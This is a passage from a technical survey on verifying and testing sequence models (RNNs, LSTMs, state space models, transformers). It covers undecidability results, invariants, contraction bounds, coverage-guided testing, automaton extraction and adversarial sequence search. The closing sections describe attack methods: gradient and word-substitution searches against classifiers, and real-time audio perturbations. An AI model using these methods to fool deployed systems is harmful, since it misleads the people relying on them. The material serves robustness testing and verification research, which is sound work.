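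*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that no program can decide for every state space model whether there is an input it accepts. The proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, or test for zero. No program can decide for every such machine whether it halts. For a given machine, the proof builds a model that reads a list of the steps of a supposed run. One recurrent layer adds up the counter changes, another recovers the machine's previous state so that a feedforward network can check each step, and a last one counts the errors. The model accepts if it finds no error and the run ends in the halting state, so it accepts some input exactly when the machine halts. All these recurrences have constant coefficients, so the result also applies to the older, non-selective models.

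Even for a narrow network, no program can always decide whether the state ever enters a given region. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows this for a ReLU network with four units per layer whose output is repeatedly fed back as its next input. One number can store a string of bits if, in base 4, the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 0, 1, 1 become 0.133 in base 4, which is 0.484 in decimal. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.94. A result between 1 and 2 means the first bit is 0, and one between 3 and 4 means it is 1. Subtracting the digit leaves the code for the remaining bits. Operations like this let the network imitate any computer program, which makes the question undecidable. A box of starting states also contains numbers that are not valid codes, so one coordinate permanently marks every run that reads an invalid digit.

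An agent in a loop with its environment can use the environment as memory. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for ReLU controllers even with a trivial environment, integer weights and a single starting state. Consistent with this, Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm decides every unbounded temporal formula. Their bounded formulas are decidable because each time step adds a fixed number of variables and inequalities, so checking a formula becomes one finite optimisation problem that a solver can settle.

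### Finite precision

Real computers use a fixed number of bits per value, which makes many of these problems decidable. The keyword detector's hidden state consists of 64 numbers with 32 bits each, so it can take at most $2^{2048}$ values, or about $3 \times 10^{616}$. In a run with more frames than that, some state must occur twice. Removing the inputs between the two occurrences leaves a shorter run with the same ending, so if the detector can fail at all, it can fail within $2^{2048}$ frames. In principle a program could check every run up to that length, but there are far too many to check in practice. A tester who wants a finite automaton small enough to search has to learn an approximate one from samples.

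Alsmann and Lange apply the same argument to a state space model with $L$ layers of $d$ numbers and $b$ bits per number. If the model accepts any text, it accepts one of at most $2^{2Ldb}$ symbols. For two layers of 16 numbers with 8 bits each, this bound is about $10^{154}$. A program can search for such a text by generating it symbol by symbol and storing only the current state and a counter. This takes little memory but may take exponential time. With diagonal matrices that depend on the input, as in Mamba, deciding whether the model accepts any text is PSPACE-complete, even at six bits per number.

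Transformers can be harder to analyse because a later position can attend to any earlier one. Bergsträßer and colleagues study models in which each attention head selects exactly one position. Such a model can check that a text counts upwards correctly from 0000 to 0001, 0010 and so on to 1111. At each separator, a head finds the previous separator and compares the two numbers. With such lists arranged in rows and the columns checked as well, a transformer whose size is polynomial in $n$ can reject every text shorter than $2^{2^n}$ symbols and still accept a longer one. For $n = 5$ the shortest accepted text has at least 4.3 billion symbols, and for $n = 10$ at least $10^{308}$. Tests on texts of practical length would therefore produce only rejections, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the model rejects every text.

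| Model | Any length, exact or growing precision | Limited length | Any length, fixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoders with hardmax (Sälzer and colleagues) | undecidable | NP-complete | in NEXPTIME if the position codes repeat; NEXPTIME-hard for arbitrary codes |
| Transformers whose heads select one position (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | EXPSPACE-complete | – | EXPSPACE-complete |
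| State space models (Alsmann and Lange) | undecidable | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete with input-dependent diagonal matrices |
| ReLU networks applied repeatedly, width 4 (Bournez and colleagues) | undecidable | NP-complete | – |

The NP results measure difficulty against the length limit itself. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete for the hardmax encoders and the repeated ReLU networks when difficulty is measured against the number of digits in the limit, which is seven for a limit of one million.

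For verification to be decidable, rounding also has to apply everywhere in the model. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) cites a proof that verification is undecidable for C-RASP, a small formal language that corresponds to softmax transformers with limited precision everywhere except inside the attention computation.

All these results describe the worst case. They do not establish how hard it is to verify a particular trained network, and they do not apply to methods that may return "inconclusive".

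### Bounds that each step preserves

Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling the network by guessing a bound on the hidden state and proving that each step preserves it. In their toy network, $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs between −3 and 3, they aim to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. They guess that the state before step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$.

1. Before step 1 the state is 0, and so is the bound.
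2. If the bound holds before step $t$, then $h_t \le 3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the bound for the next step.
3. For $t \le 5$, the output is therefore at most 15.

An ordinary feedforward verifier can check the last two points on a single copy of the network, with the old state and the time $t$ as additional inputs. The number of steps appears only as a limit on $t$, so the network does not grow as steps are added.

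For a single memory unit, the program finds the slope of the bound by binary search. With a slope of 2, point 2 fails because an input of 3 raises the state by more than the bound allows. A slope of 4 satisfies point 2, but it only limits the fifth output to $4 \cdot 4 + 3 = 19$. Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 proves the claim.

When a layer has several memory units, their bounds depend on one another. Suppose a unit adds its own previous state, the previous state of a second unit and an input of at most 3. A slope of 8 works for the first unit if the second is always zero. But if the second needs a slope of 2, the first can reach $10(t-1) + 3$, which exceeds $8t$ from the fourth step on. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer solver to choose all the slopes together. Such a solver optimises over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and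 these variables can represent whether each ReLU is on or off.

The method was tested on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, with two to eight memory units in each recurrent layer. The original input was one fixed vector repeated for 2 to 20 steps, and each coordinate could change by up to 0.01 at every step. It proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and the other 931 were inconclusive. On a smaller network, it settled a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours.

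These queries are easier to prove than general robustness. Real speech changes from step to step, and each query only tested whether the speaker with the second-highest score could overtake the top-scoring one. The share of queries proved also fell as sequences got longer. The linear bounds keep rising with $t$, while the actual states usually do not.

Because the bound grows, such a proof still needs a last step. A proof for every length needs an invariant in the strict sense, a fixed set of states that no step can leave. For the toy network no finite upper limit works, since one more input of 3 always pushes the state past it. But if the network loses a tenth of its state at each step,

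$$h_t = \max(0,\; 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

the interval from 0 to 30 is an invariant, because $0.9 \cdot 30 + 3 = 30$. A run that starts at zero therefore stays at or below 30 forever. The interval from 0 to 20 is not an invariant, since the next state could be 21.

### Agents acting on an environment

A network that controls a vehicle changes its own future inputs, so a proof has to cover the network and its environment together. For unbounded temporal formulas, Hosseini and colleagues combine three methods that can each settle only some claims.

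Path unrolling follows all possible runs for a limited number of steps. It can disprove that a property always holds by finding a violation, and it can prove that a goal is eventually reached if every run reaches it within that limit.

Searching for a repeating loop, called a lasso, can disprove a claim that every run eventually reaches a goal. If a run returns to an earlier combined state of environment and memory without having reached the goal, it can repeat that loop forever. However, the algorithm printed in the paper reports a loop whenever some state is reachable at two different times, even if no single run visits that state twice. For example, if a number starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and rises by 1 at each step, one run starts at 1 and another reaches 1 a step after starting at 0. The algorithm would then wrongly conclude that some run stays below 5 forever. The check is correct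 when there is only one starting state and no randomness.

Invariant synthesis can prove that a property holds at every step of a sequence of any length. One version starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds the states the system can reach next, until no new ones appear. Another starts from every conceivable state and follows them forwards until all the remaining states are safe. It separately checks the first few steps of runs from the initial states.

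The leaky network shows why both are useful. Suppose the claim is that the state never exceeds 50. Starting from zero, the upper limit rises to 3, then 5.7, then 8.1, and approaches 30 without reaching it, so the set never stops growing. Starting from all states between 0 and 100, the upper limit falls to 93, then 86.7, and is below 50 after 12 steps. A run from zero reaches at most 21.5 in those 12 steps, so the claim holds at every step.

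To compute these sets, Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation, which is fast but approximate. In one of their examples, two inputs between 0 and 1 feed a recurrent unit:

$$z_t = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_2 - x_1) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big)$$

If bound propagation treats the two inner terms separately, it allows $z$ to rise by 1 at every step. But the subtracted term is always at least as large as the other, so $z$ stays at zero. An exact mixed-integer solver finds this, but it may need exponential time. The combined method uses the approximate bounds to identify ReLUs that are always on or always off, so the solver has fewer cases to check.

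A controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, for all four angle limits tested. A controller with a single layer of 16 units failed at every limit, and one with 32 units was much harder to verify. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. A second experiment tested whether a pendulum eventually swings upright. Bound propagation alone did not settle any of these cases. Because the pendulum's starting position was uncertain, the refutations are reliable only if the software uses a stricter loop check than the one printed in the paper.

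For a lunar lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, they compared running times on a bounded claim, that the lander's tilt is within a limit after a given number of steps. The table shows the times in seconds for the strictest limit:

| Steps | Full unrolling | Earlier mixed-integer method | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
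| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

At ten steps, the combined method was 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the earlier mixed-integer method across the three angle limits. This is less than the "order of magnitude" stated in the paper's text. In a task with two or four agents, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. An unbounded proof can therefore take less time than a bounded one over many steps, provided that the search finds an invariant early.

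### Stability

The leaky network was easy to verify because it gradually forgets its starting state. A recurrent model is contracting if each step shrinks the difference between any two states by at least a fixed factor $a < 1$, given the same input:

$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x)\| \le a\,\|h - h'\|$$

Suppose also that an input error of size $\epsilon$ moves the next state by at most $b\,\epsilon$. If $d_t$ is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states, then

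$$d_t \le a\,d_{t-1} + b\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_t \le a^t d_0 + \frac{b\,\epsilon}{1 - a}$$

The first term is the effect of a wrong starting state, which fades. The second limits the total effect of all input errors for a sequence of any length, as in the earlier one-number model. With $a = 0.9$, $b = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is again 0.10. Suppose a change of 1 in the state moves the detector's score by at most 0.5. Then, apart from the fading effect of the starting state, noise can never move the score by more than 0.05, so any frame whose original score is further than that from the threshold keeps its result, however long the detector runs. This guarantee limits how far the disturbed run can move from the original one, but it does not show that the original output was correct.

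For a simple $\tanh$ network, it is enough that the recurrent weight matrix has a norm below 1, as in the water-tank networks of Hamelbeck and Schiffer. The choice of norm matters. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has an ordinary norm of 1.21 and fails the test. If distances count the second coordinate ten times as heavily, the norm falls to 0.55, which proves that the same network is contracting.

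Control theory uses the related notion of input-to-state stability, which limits the size of the state itself:

$$\|h_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0\|, t) + \gamma\big(\max_{s \le t} \|x_s\|\big)$$

Here $\beta$ decays to zero over time, and $\gamma$ grows with the largest input and is zero when all inputs are zero. Robustness requires the incremental version, which similarly bounds the difference between two runs. A bounded state is not enough. The state of the model $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ stays between −1 and 1, but it converges to about 0.96 from a tiny positive start and to about −0.96 from a tiny negative one.

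An LSTM has a bounded cell state whenever its inputs are bounded. Its hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, so the number that enters the forget gate's sigmoid cannot exceed some limit $F$. The gate then never exceeds $\varphi = \sigma(F) < 1$, and each step adds at most 1 to the cell. Starting from zero, the cell state therefore stays below

$$\frac{1}{1 - \varphi} = 1 + e^F$$

which is about 21 for $F = 3$ and 404 for $F = 6$.

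Contraction is harder to guarantee because the gates themselves depend on the hidden state. Consider an LSTM with one unit that starts from a cell state of zero. Let $u_f$, $u_i$, $u_g$ and $u_o$ be the absolute recurrent weights of the forget gate, input gate, new content and output gate. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4 and the slope of $\tanh$ at most 1. Adding up the worst cases shows that differences between two runs die out if

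$$\frac{u_f}{4(1 - \varphi)} + \frac{u_i}{4} + u_g \;<\; (1 - \varphi)\left(1 - \frac{u_o}{4}\right)$$

If all four weights are equal, they may be as large as 0.26 for $\varphi = 0.5$ but only 0.026 for $\varphi = 0.9$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a trained LSTM may violate it and still forget disturbances. Training can include a penalty for violating such a condition. Recurrent equilibrium networks instead use a weight parameterisation in which every setting yields a contracting model.

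A Mamba layer's decay factors are below one, but they get arbitrarily close to one as the step size approaches zero. No single bound $a < 1$ therefore holds for all of them unless the step size has a lower limit. A stability proof for the recurrent layers of a hybrid model does not extend to the whole model, because attention does not fade with distance.

Bournez and colleagues' construction multiplies a number by 4 at each simulated step, so they suspect that networks that never magnify differences are also easier to verify. They have not proved this, and their conjecture concerns networks without further inputs. The recurrent layers in Alsmann and Lange's undecidability proof multiply old values by factors of at most one, so preventing magnification in each layer separately is not enough to make verification decidable when inputs keep arriving.

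### The cost in memory

Contraction removes useful information along with disturbances. Suppose a single event, such as a spoken command, moves a one-number state by 2. After $k$ further steps, $2a^k$ of this remains. If noise can move the state by up to $0.01/(1-a)$ in either direction, a later layer can be certain that the event happened only while

$$2a^k > \frac{0.02}{1 - a}$$

With $a = 0.9$ this holds for 21 steps, and with $a = 0.97$, where forgetting is slower, it holds for 36. With $a = 0.99$ forgetting is slower still, but it never holds because the accumulated noise can be as large as the signal.

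In exact arithmetic, a contracting model can still store its entire input history. Alsmann and Lange use the recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t$ with inputs 0 and 1. Each step shrinks differences between states by a factor of four, but the base-4 digits of $h_t$ still record every input. Reading the input from ten steps ago requires a precision of about one in a million. With noise of 0.01 per step, only the current input and the two before it can be recovered with certainty.

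This loss matters when the task depends on older inputs. A controller that uses only the last second of sensor data can discard everything older, but a model that must answer a question about the first page of a long document has to retain information from that page. An attacker may try to make the model lose that information sooner.

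## Testing hidden states through finite models and coverage

When no invariant or contraction proof is available, a tester can still run the model on many sequences and look for failures, but it is hard to know when to stop. Software engineers use coverage to help decide, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests have executed. A recurrent network executes the same lines at every step, so line coverage is complete after the first input. The hidden state does differ between inputs, but a tester has to turn it into something countable before measuring its coverage.

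### From hidden states to a Markov chain

The states of the toy network $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$ can be divided into three cells: A for values below 1, B from 1 to just below 2, and C from 2 to 3. The training sequence 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 takes the state from 0 through 0.5, 2, 1 and 0, giving the path A, A, C, B, A. A second training sequence, 1, 1 and −2, gives A, B, C, A. Together they contain seven different moves between cells. Three of these start in A and each occurs once, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move.

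Testing the network on 0.5, 0.4 and 1.5 produces the path A, A, A, C. This test covers two of the three cells (67%) but only two of the seven moves (29%).

The chain summarizes the network but cannot replace it in a proof, because it groups together states that can behave differently. The states 0.1 and 0.9 both lie in A, but an input of 1.2 moves 0.1 to B and 0.9 to C.

In *DeepStellar*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) build such chains for real networks. They run the trained network on its training data and record the hidden state after every step. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the recorded states vary most. They keep the first $k$ directions and divide each into $m$ equal intervals, which gives $m^k$ cells. Only cells that contain a recorded state become states of the chain.

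For an LSTM that reads handwritten digits row by row and has 128 numbers in its state, $k = 3$ and $m = 10$ gave 632 visited cells and 6,186 moves, or about ten moves per cell. Using $k = 6$ and $m = 40$ gave 194,765 cells and 213,978 moves, or about 1.1 per cell. A chain that fine mostly reproduces individual training sequences. A coarse chain can omit a direction that determines the output, because the analysis discards directions in which the states vary little.

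They define five coverage criteria on the chain:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Basic state coverage | Share of the training cells that the tests visit |
| Weighted state coverage | The same, with more weight on cells that training visited often |
| $n$-step boundary coverage | Share of the cells just outside the training region, up to $n$ grid steps away, that the tests reach |
| Basic transition coverage | Share of the training moves that the tests repeat |
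| Weighted transition coverage | The same, with more weight on likely moves |

On the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, 100 ordinary recordings covered 67.9% of the cells in a grid with $k = 3$ and $m = 10$. Adding 1,100 adversarial recordings raised this to 74.1%, but adding 1,100 recordings with mild changes in speed, volume or background noise raised it to 74.5%. Transition coverage separated the two groups better, at 44.0% with the adversarial recordings and 37.9% with the mildly changed ones. More test inputs of almost any kind raise coverage, so an increase alone does not show that the new tests are harder.

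### Using the chain as a detector

The same chain can help detect adversarial inputs while a model is in use. Du, Xie and colleagues measure the similarity of two inputs as the number of cells that both visit, divided by the number that at least one visits. They compute the same ratio for moves. The recordings "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" had a similarity of 0.71 by cells and 0.64 by moves.

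To check a recording, the detector synthesises speech from the recogniser's transcript and compares the paths of the two recordings. The paths should be similar if the transcript is right and differ if an attacker has made one sentence transcribe as another. For digit images, the detector compares the input's path with those of training images of the predicted digit.

The best detection scores among 13 grids were 89% for speech and 97% for digits. Du, Xie and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 50% is chance, and the speech detector scored 50% on the finest grids, probably because even two similar recordings then share hardly any cells. The attacks targeted only the recogniser or classifier. An attacker who knew about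 the detector could also try to keep the path normal, and the scores give little evidence of how well the detector would catch such attacks.

*DeepCover* (2024) continues this line of work, with state machines that serve both to measure coverage and to predict errors during use.

### Criteria for change over time

A grid represents the hidden state as a point and leaves out what the parts of an LSTM do. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines coverage criteria for the gates and for how the memory changes over time. The paper's tool is called testRNN.

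Step-wise coverage is based on how much the hidden state changes between neighbouring steps. To measure the change, it sums the positive and negative entries of the hidden state separately, then adds the absolute changes in the two sums. If the state goes from (0.5, −0.2) to (0.8, −0.5), the change is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, although the overall sum stays at 0.3. A step counts as covered once some test produces a change there above a threshold. In film reviews, words such as "horrible" and "fun" caused larger changes than "movie" or "had". But the measure misses changes that cancel out within the positive or negative entries, so going from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.5) counts as no change.

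Boundary coverage measures whether the tests produce extreme values, such as a forget gate that keeps nearly everything. Temporal coverage divides the curve of a quantity over time into five segments, averages each segment, and labels each average low, medium or high. This gives $3^5 = 243$ possible patterns, and the coverage is the share of them that the tests produce.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) explain in *RNN-Test* why neuron coverage, the usual measure for feedforward networks, is of little use for recurrent ones. It counts the neurons whose output has exceeded a threshold at least once. When they applied it to a language model with two layers and ten steps, treating each layer at each step as one neuron, at most four inputs were enough to reach 100% coverage.

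Their replacement, hidden state coverage, counts an entry as covered when it is the largest in its vector, because the largest entry often decides the prediction. Taken literally, the printed formula always gives $1/E$ for vectors with $E$ entries, whatever the inputs, because each vector has one largest entry, ties aside. The program presumably counts an entry as covered once any input has made it the largest. A second criterion, cell state coverage, divides the values of an LSTM's cell state into five ranges and measures how many values fall into each.

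### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Coverage-guided testing changes an input at random and, if the new version increases coverage, keeps it to change further. Du, Xie and colleagues ran this for six hours, starting from 100 images of digits, on an LSTM and on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. One of the methods they compared it with, DeepTest, uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network.

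| Method | Transition coverage, LSTM | Failures, LSTM | Transition coverage, GRU | Failures, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 53.4% | 87,596 | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 96.4% | 41,614 | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| Random | 73.9% | 2,219 | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 26.2% | 300 | 21.3% | 244 |

Guidance clearly helped in this experiment, but the amount of coverage did not predict the number of failures. State guidance covered fewer moves than random testing but found far more failures. The abstract's claim of three times as many failures as random testing fits only the GRU, since the LSTM had 39 times as many. Each distinct input also counts as a separate failure, but thousands of variations on one digit image may all expose the same weakness.

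Guo and colleagues found that the correlation between coverage and the damage their tests did was weak or even negative. On DeepSpeech, a search guided only by hidden state coverage succeeded on 40% of recordings, about the same as random noise (41%). A gradient-based attack succeeded on 90%, and adding any of the coverage criteria left that figure unchanged. The DeepSpeech test used only 20 recordings, so small differences between these figures are not meaningful. On a spelling corrector, however, cell state coverage alone did slightly better than their complete method, at 78% against 76%.

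The doubts began with image classifiers. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. Guo and colleagues respond to a related criticism, that coverage guidance only finds what ordinary attacks already find. They argue that this criticism applies to neuron coverage but not to their state criteria, which led to visibly different changes. They support this with a two-dimensional plot of the changes to a single test input.

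Huang and colleagues defend coverage by arguing that it need not track adversarial examples, because its purpose is to produce varied and natural tests that expose different kinds of defect. They found that thousands of tests derived from images of a single digit could hardly reach high coverage. This result supports using low coverage as a warning that a test set leaves out part of the model's behaviour, but it does not support treating high coverage as evidence of robustness.

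Using the coverage criteria as targets also risks optimising for the score. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) avoided doing so for this reason in *testRNN*, the earlier description of the tool. The later version does use the criteria as targets. Once random changes stop raising coverage, a genetic algorithm searches for inputs that meet the remaining conditions.

### Learning an automaton from queries

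Unlike a Markov chain of cells, a finite automaton records which input causes which move. It has a finite number of states, reads one symbol at a time, moves according to a fixed table, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. It can stand in for a recurrent network that reads strings of symbols and outputs yes or no.

Dana Angluin's algorithm L\* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string, which only requires running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string, and returns a string on which they differ if it doesn't. In practice, nobody can answer equivalence queries exactly for a recurrent network, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate the answer.

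An automaton extracted from a recurrent network can be compared with the network on random strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead compare the automaton with a second finite model, which they obtain by dividing up the network's state space. Du, Xie and colleagues describe how a classifier refines this division during the process by separating state vectors that the previous division had grouped together.

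Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the property under test steer the learning:

1. L\* proposes an automaton that fits the network's answers so far.
2. A model checker searches for a string that the automaton accepts and the specification forbids. This search is exact, because both are finite.
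3. If there is such a string, the program runs it on the network. If the network accepts it, the program has found a real failure. If not, the automaton was wrong, and L\* corrects it.
4. If there is no such string, the program looks for random strings that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If it finds one, L\* corrects the automaton. Otherwise the program reports that the property holds.

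Suppose a network should accept only the alternating strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, but has in fact learned to accept any string that begins with a and ends with b. It rejects the empty string, a and b, so the first automaton rejects everything and violates nothing. Random testing soon finds that the network accepts ab. The next automaton has three states:

| State | Accepting | After a | After b |
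|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | no | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | yes | 2 | 3 |

This automaton accepts three forbidden strings of length three: aab, abb and bab. If the model checker returns bab, which the network rejects, L\* adds a state. If it returns aab, which the network accepts, the failure is real. Another a in state 2 leads back to state 2, so the tester can look for more failures by trying aaab, aaaab and longer versions. The network accepts all of them, which suggests that it does not check neighbouring symbols at all.

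Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such a family of failures in one of their networks. The first failure was abcee, and the network wrongly accepted every string made of 1 to 100 copies of abce followed by e. They found repeatable failures of this kind for 81 of 109 counterexamples.

A finite automaton cannot express every requirement. For example, it cannot check that brackets or XML tags are balanced, because that requires counting the open ones, and their number has no limit. The tester can still check a weaker condition, such as that every opening tag has a closing tag of the same name somewhere after it.

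The main experiment used LSTMs trained to imitate 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols, with 138 specifications in all:

| Method | Specifications with a failure found | Average length of the failing string | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 111 | 92 s |
| Learn an automaton first, then check it | 30 | 7 | 444 s |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 11 | 21 s |

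Random testing found the most failures, but its failing strings were ten times as long and harder to interpret. Learning the automaton before checking the property took longest, because this method also models behaviour unrelated to the property. Its automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

In a second experiment, seven networks had to recognise chains of contacts between people. Property-directed verification found a failing input of length two for each network, usually in less than a second. Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned wrong connections. But the valid training chains had between 5 and 15 members, so the failures may be partly due to the unfamiliar length.

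### What the guarantee covers

A reported failure is certain, because the network itself has accepted the forbidden string. A report that the property holds is less certain, because the proof in step 2 concerns the automaton, and only random testing connects the automaton to the network. Together, the proof and the testing guarantee, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, that a random string is a failure with probability below $\varepsilon$. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ to 0.0005, which requires about 16,600 strings in the first round. Later rounds need more, because each round is another chance to pass by luck.

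The guarantee depends on how the program draws the strings. Suppose each string ends with probability 0.1 at each step, so that the average length is nine. Only about 27 strings in a million have 100 symbols or more. A network that failed on all of them would still satisfy the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, even though a recurrent memory is most likely to fail on long inputs.

The method of drawing strings also affects how many failures testing finds. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods on the same specifications. Generating strings from the proposed automaton found 109 failures, random strings found 94, and searching for strings on which the network was undecided found only 30.

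The same method can check robustness to edits, including insertions and deletions, because a finite automaton can recognise the set of strings within a given edit distance of an original. However, the printed definition of robustness requires only that misclassified neighbours have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ among all strings. For a string of 50 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, all the versions with up to five substitutions together have a probability of at most about two in a billion, so a network would pass even if it misclassified all of them. A claim of robustness is meaningful only if the program draws its strings from the neighbourhood itself, as the two random-testing methods in the comparison did. Every method found the networks robust, but the languages were simple and the networks were already 100% accurate on them.

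### Transformers and state space models

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers criteria for transformers as well as recurrent networks. The methods above do not carry over directly to transformers, because a key-value cache grows with every token and so has no fixed set of coordinates to divide into cells. A tester could instead divide the space of vectors that a layer produces at the current position, but two contexts with the same current vector may lead to different outputs later, because later tokens attend to the whole cache.

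A grid is possible in principle for the fixed-size state of a Mamba layer. But a grid over three to six directions would discard nearly all of the 2.1 million numbers in the state of a Nemotron 3 Ultra layer, and the model could lose a stored fact while its state stayed in the same grid cell.

Learning an automaton needs only the model's answers, so it works with either recurrence or attention. The number of queries grows with the vocabulary. An automaton with 26 states and five symbols has 130 entries in its table, and with 100,000 tokens it would have 2.6 million, each requiring at least one query. A tester can instead use a few complete messages as symbols, such as a refund request, an order number and a cancellation, and record whether the model approves the refund. The result then applies only to those wordings. L\* also assumes that the same string always gets the same answer, so the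 tester has to switch off random sampling.

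## Searching for adversarial sequences

An adversarial search targets a particular failure, unlike testing with random strings or coverage criteria. It starts from an input that the model handles correctly and repeatedly changes it to increase the model's error. Anyone can confirm a failure found this way by running the model on the changed input. If the search finds no failure, the model may be robust, or the search may have been too weak to find one.

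### Gradients through time

For numeric inputs the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in attacks climbs rather than descends. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives the harmful direction for every input value, and each round takes a small step of size $\eta$ that way:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x + \delta))\big)$$

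Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the perturbation set to the edge of that set. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single full-size step.

In an image classifier the gradient passes back through a fixed number of layers. In a recurrent network it also passes back through time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{i+1}}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_i}$$

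In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) computed such derivatives by unrolling the network. One of their models read synthetic sequences of ten steps, in which each output depended on an input one or two steps earlier. To change one output without changing the others, they looked for an input with a large derivative for that output and small derivatives for the rest. In their example, changing inputs at steps 4 and 6 altered the outputs at steps 5 and 8. They gave no success rate for this model.

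The loss has to match the specification. The keyword detector misses a keyword only if its score stays below 0.8 at every permitted frame, so the search should minimize the highest score across those frames. Minimizing only the last score could leave a detection a few frames earlier.

In a transformer, the gradient passes through as many layers to reach an early token as a late one. The gradient does not pass through generated text, because choosing a token is a discrete step, so a tester can instead fix an undesired continuation and search for inputs that make it more probable.

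### Replacing words

A gradient step on a word's embedding usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Papernot and colleagues therefore used only the signs of the gradient. Their second target was an LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The search replaced each word it visited with the one, from a dictionary of 10,000, whose embedding lay closest to the direction expected to push the model toward an error. It stopped once the label changed. It succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing about nine of 71 words on average.

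This search did nothing to preserve meaning. In one negative review, it replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent", which made the sentence ungrammatical and added a word of praise. Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

A stricter search first lists the permitted substitutes and then ranks them. Gradient ranking estimates the effect of replacing $x_i$ with $z$ as

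$$\big(e(z) - e(x_i)\big)^\top \nabla_{e(x_i)} L$$

where $e$ gives a word's embedding. Take the earlier embeddings of "good" (1.0, 0.2), "great" (1.4, 0.5) and "bad" (0.8, −0.1), and suppose the gradient at "good" is (−1, −2). The estimate is −1.0 for "great" and 0.8 for "bad". The ranking thus prefers "bad", which changes the correct answer as well as the model's, so the tester has to exclude such words before the search begins. The estimate is also reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is not a small change. Testers therefore use it to draw up a shortlist and run the model on each candidate.

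Query ranking needs only the model's scores. The program deletes each word in turn, records how far the score drops, and tries substitutes at the most influential positions first. For ten words with four substitutes each, this takes at most 50 runs. The search can miss two changes that work only in combination. Trying every sentence with at most two changes takes 761 runs and determines whether any of them is adversarial. For a document of 1,000 words, the same search would take about eight million runs.

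### Acting before the future is known

An attacker on a live stream who waits learns more about the input but has less of it left to change. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, express the constraint as

$$r_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the change at time $t$ and $d$ is the delay for computing and playing it. Their target was a classifier of ten spoken commands, each about a second long, and the attacker could add five bursts of noise lasting 10 milliseconds each.

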